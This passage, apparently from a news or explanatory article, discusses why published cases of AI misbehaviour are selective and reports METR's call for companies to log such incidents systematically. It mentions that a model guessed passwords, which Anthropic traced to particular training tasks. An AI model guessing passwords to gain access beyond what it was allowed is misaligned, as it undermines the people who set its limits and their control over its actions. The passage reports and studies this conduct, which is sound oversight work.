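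The published cases are also selective, because companies and evaluators choose what to investigate and describe. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and trace the most serious ones to the training conditions that produced them, ideally with independent researchers involved. Anthropic could connect password guessing with particular tasks because it had the training records. An evaluator who only saw the finished model guess a password could not have told whether it had learned this from a faulty desktop task, some other reward, or human-written text.
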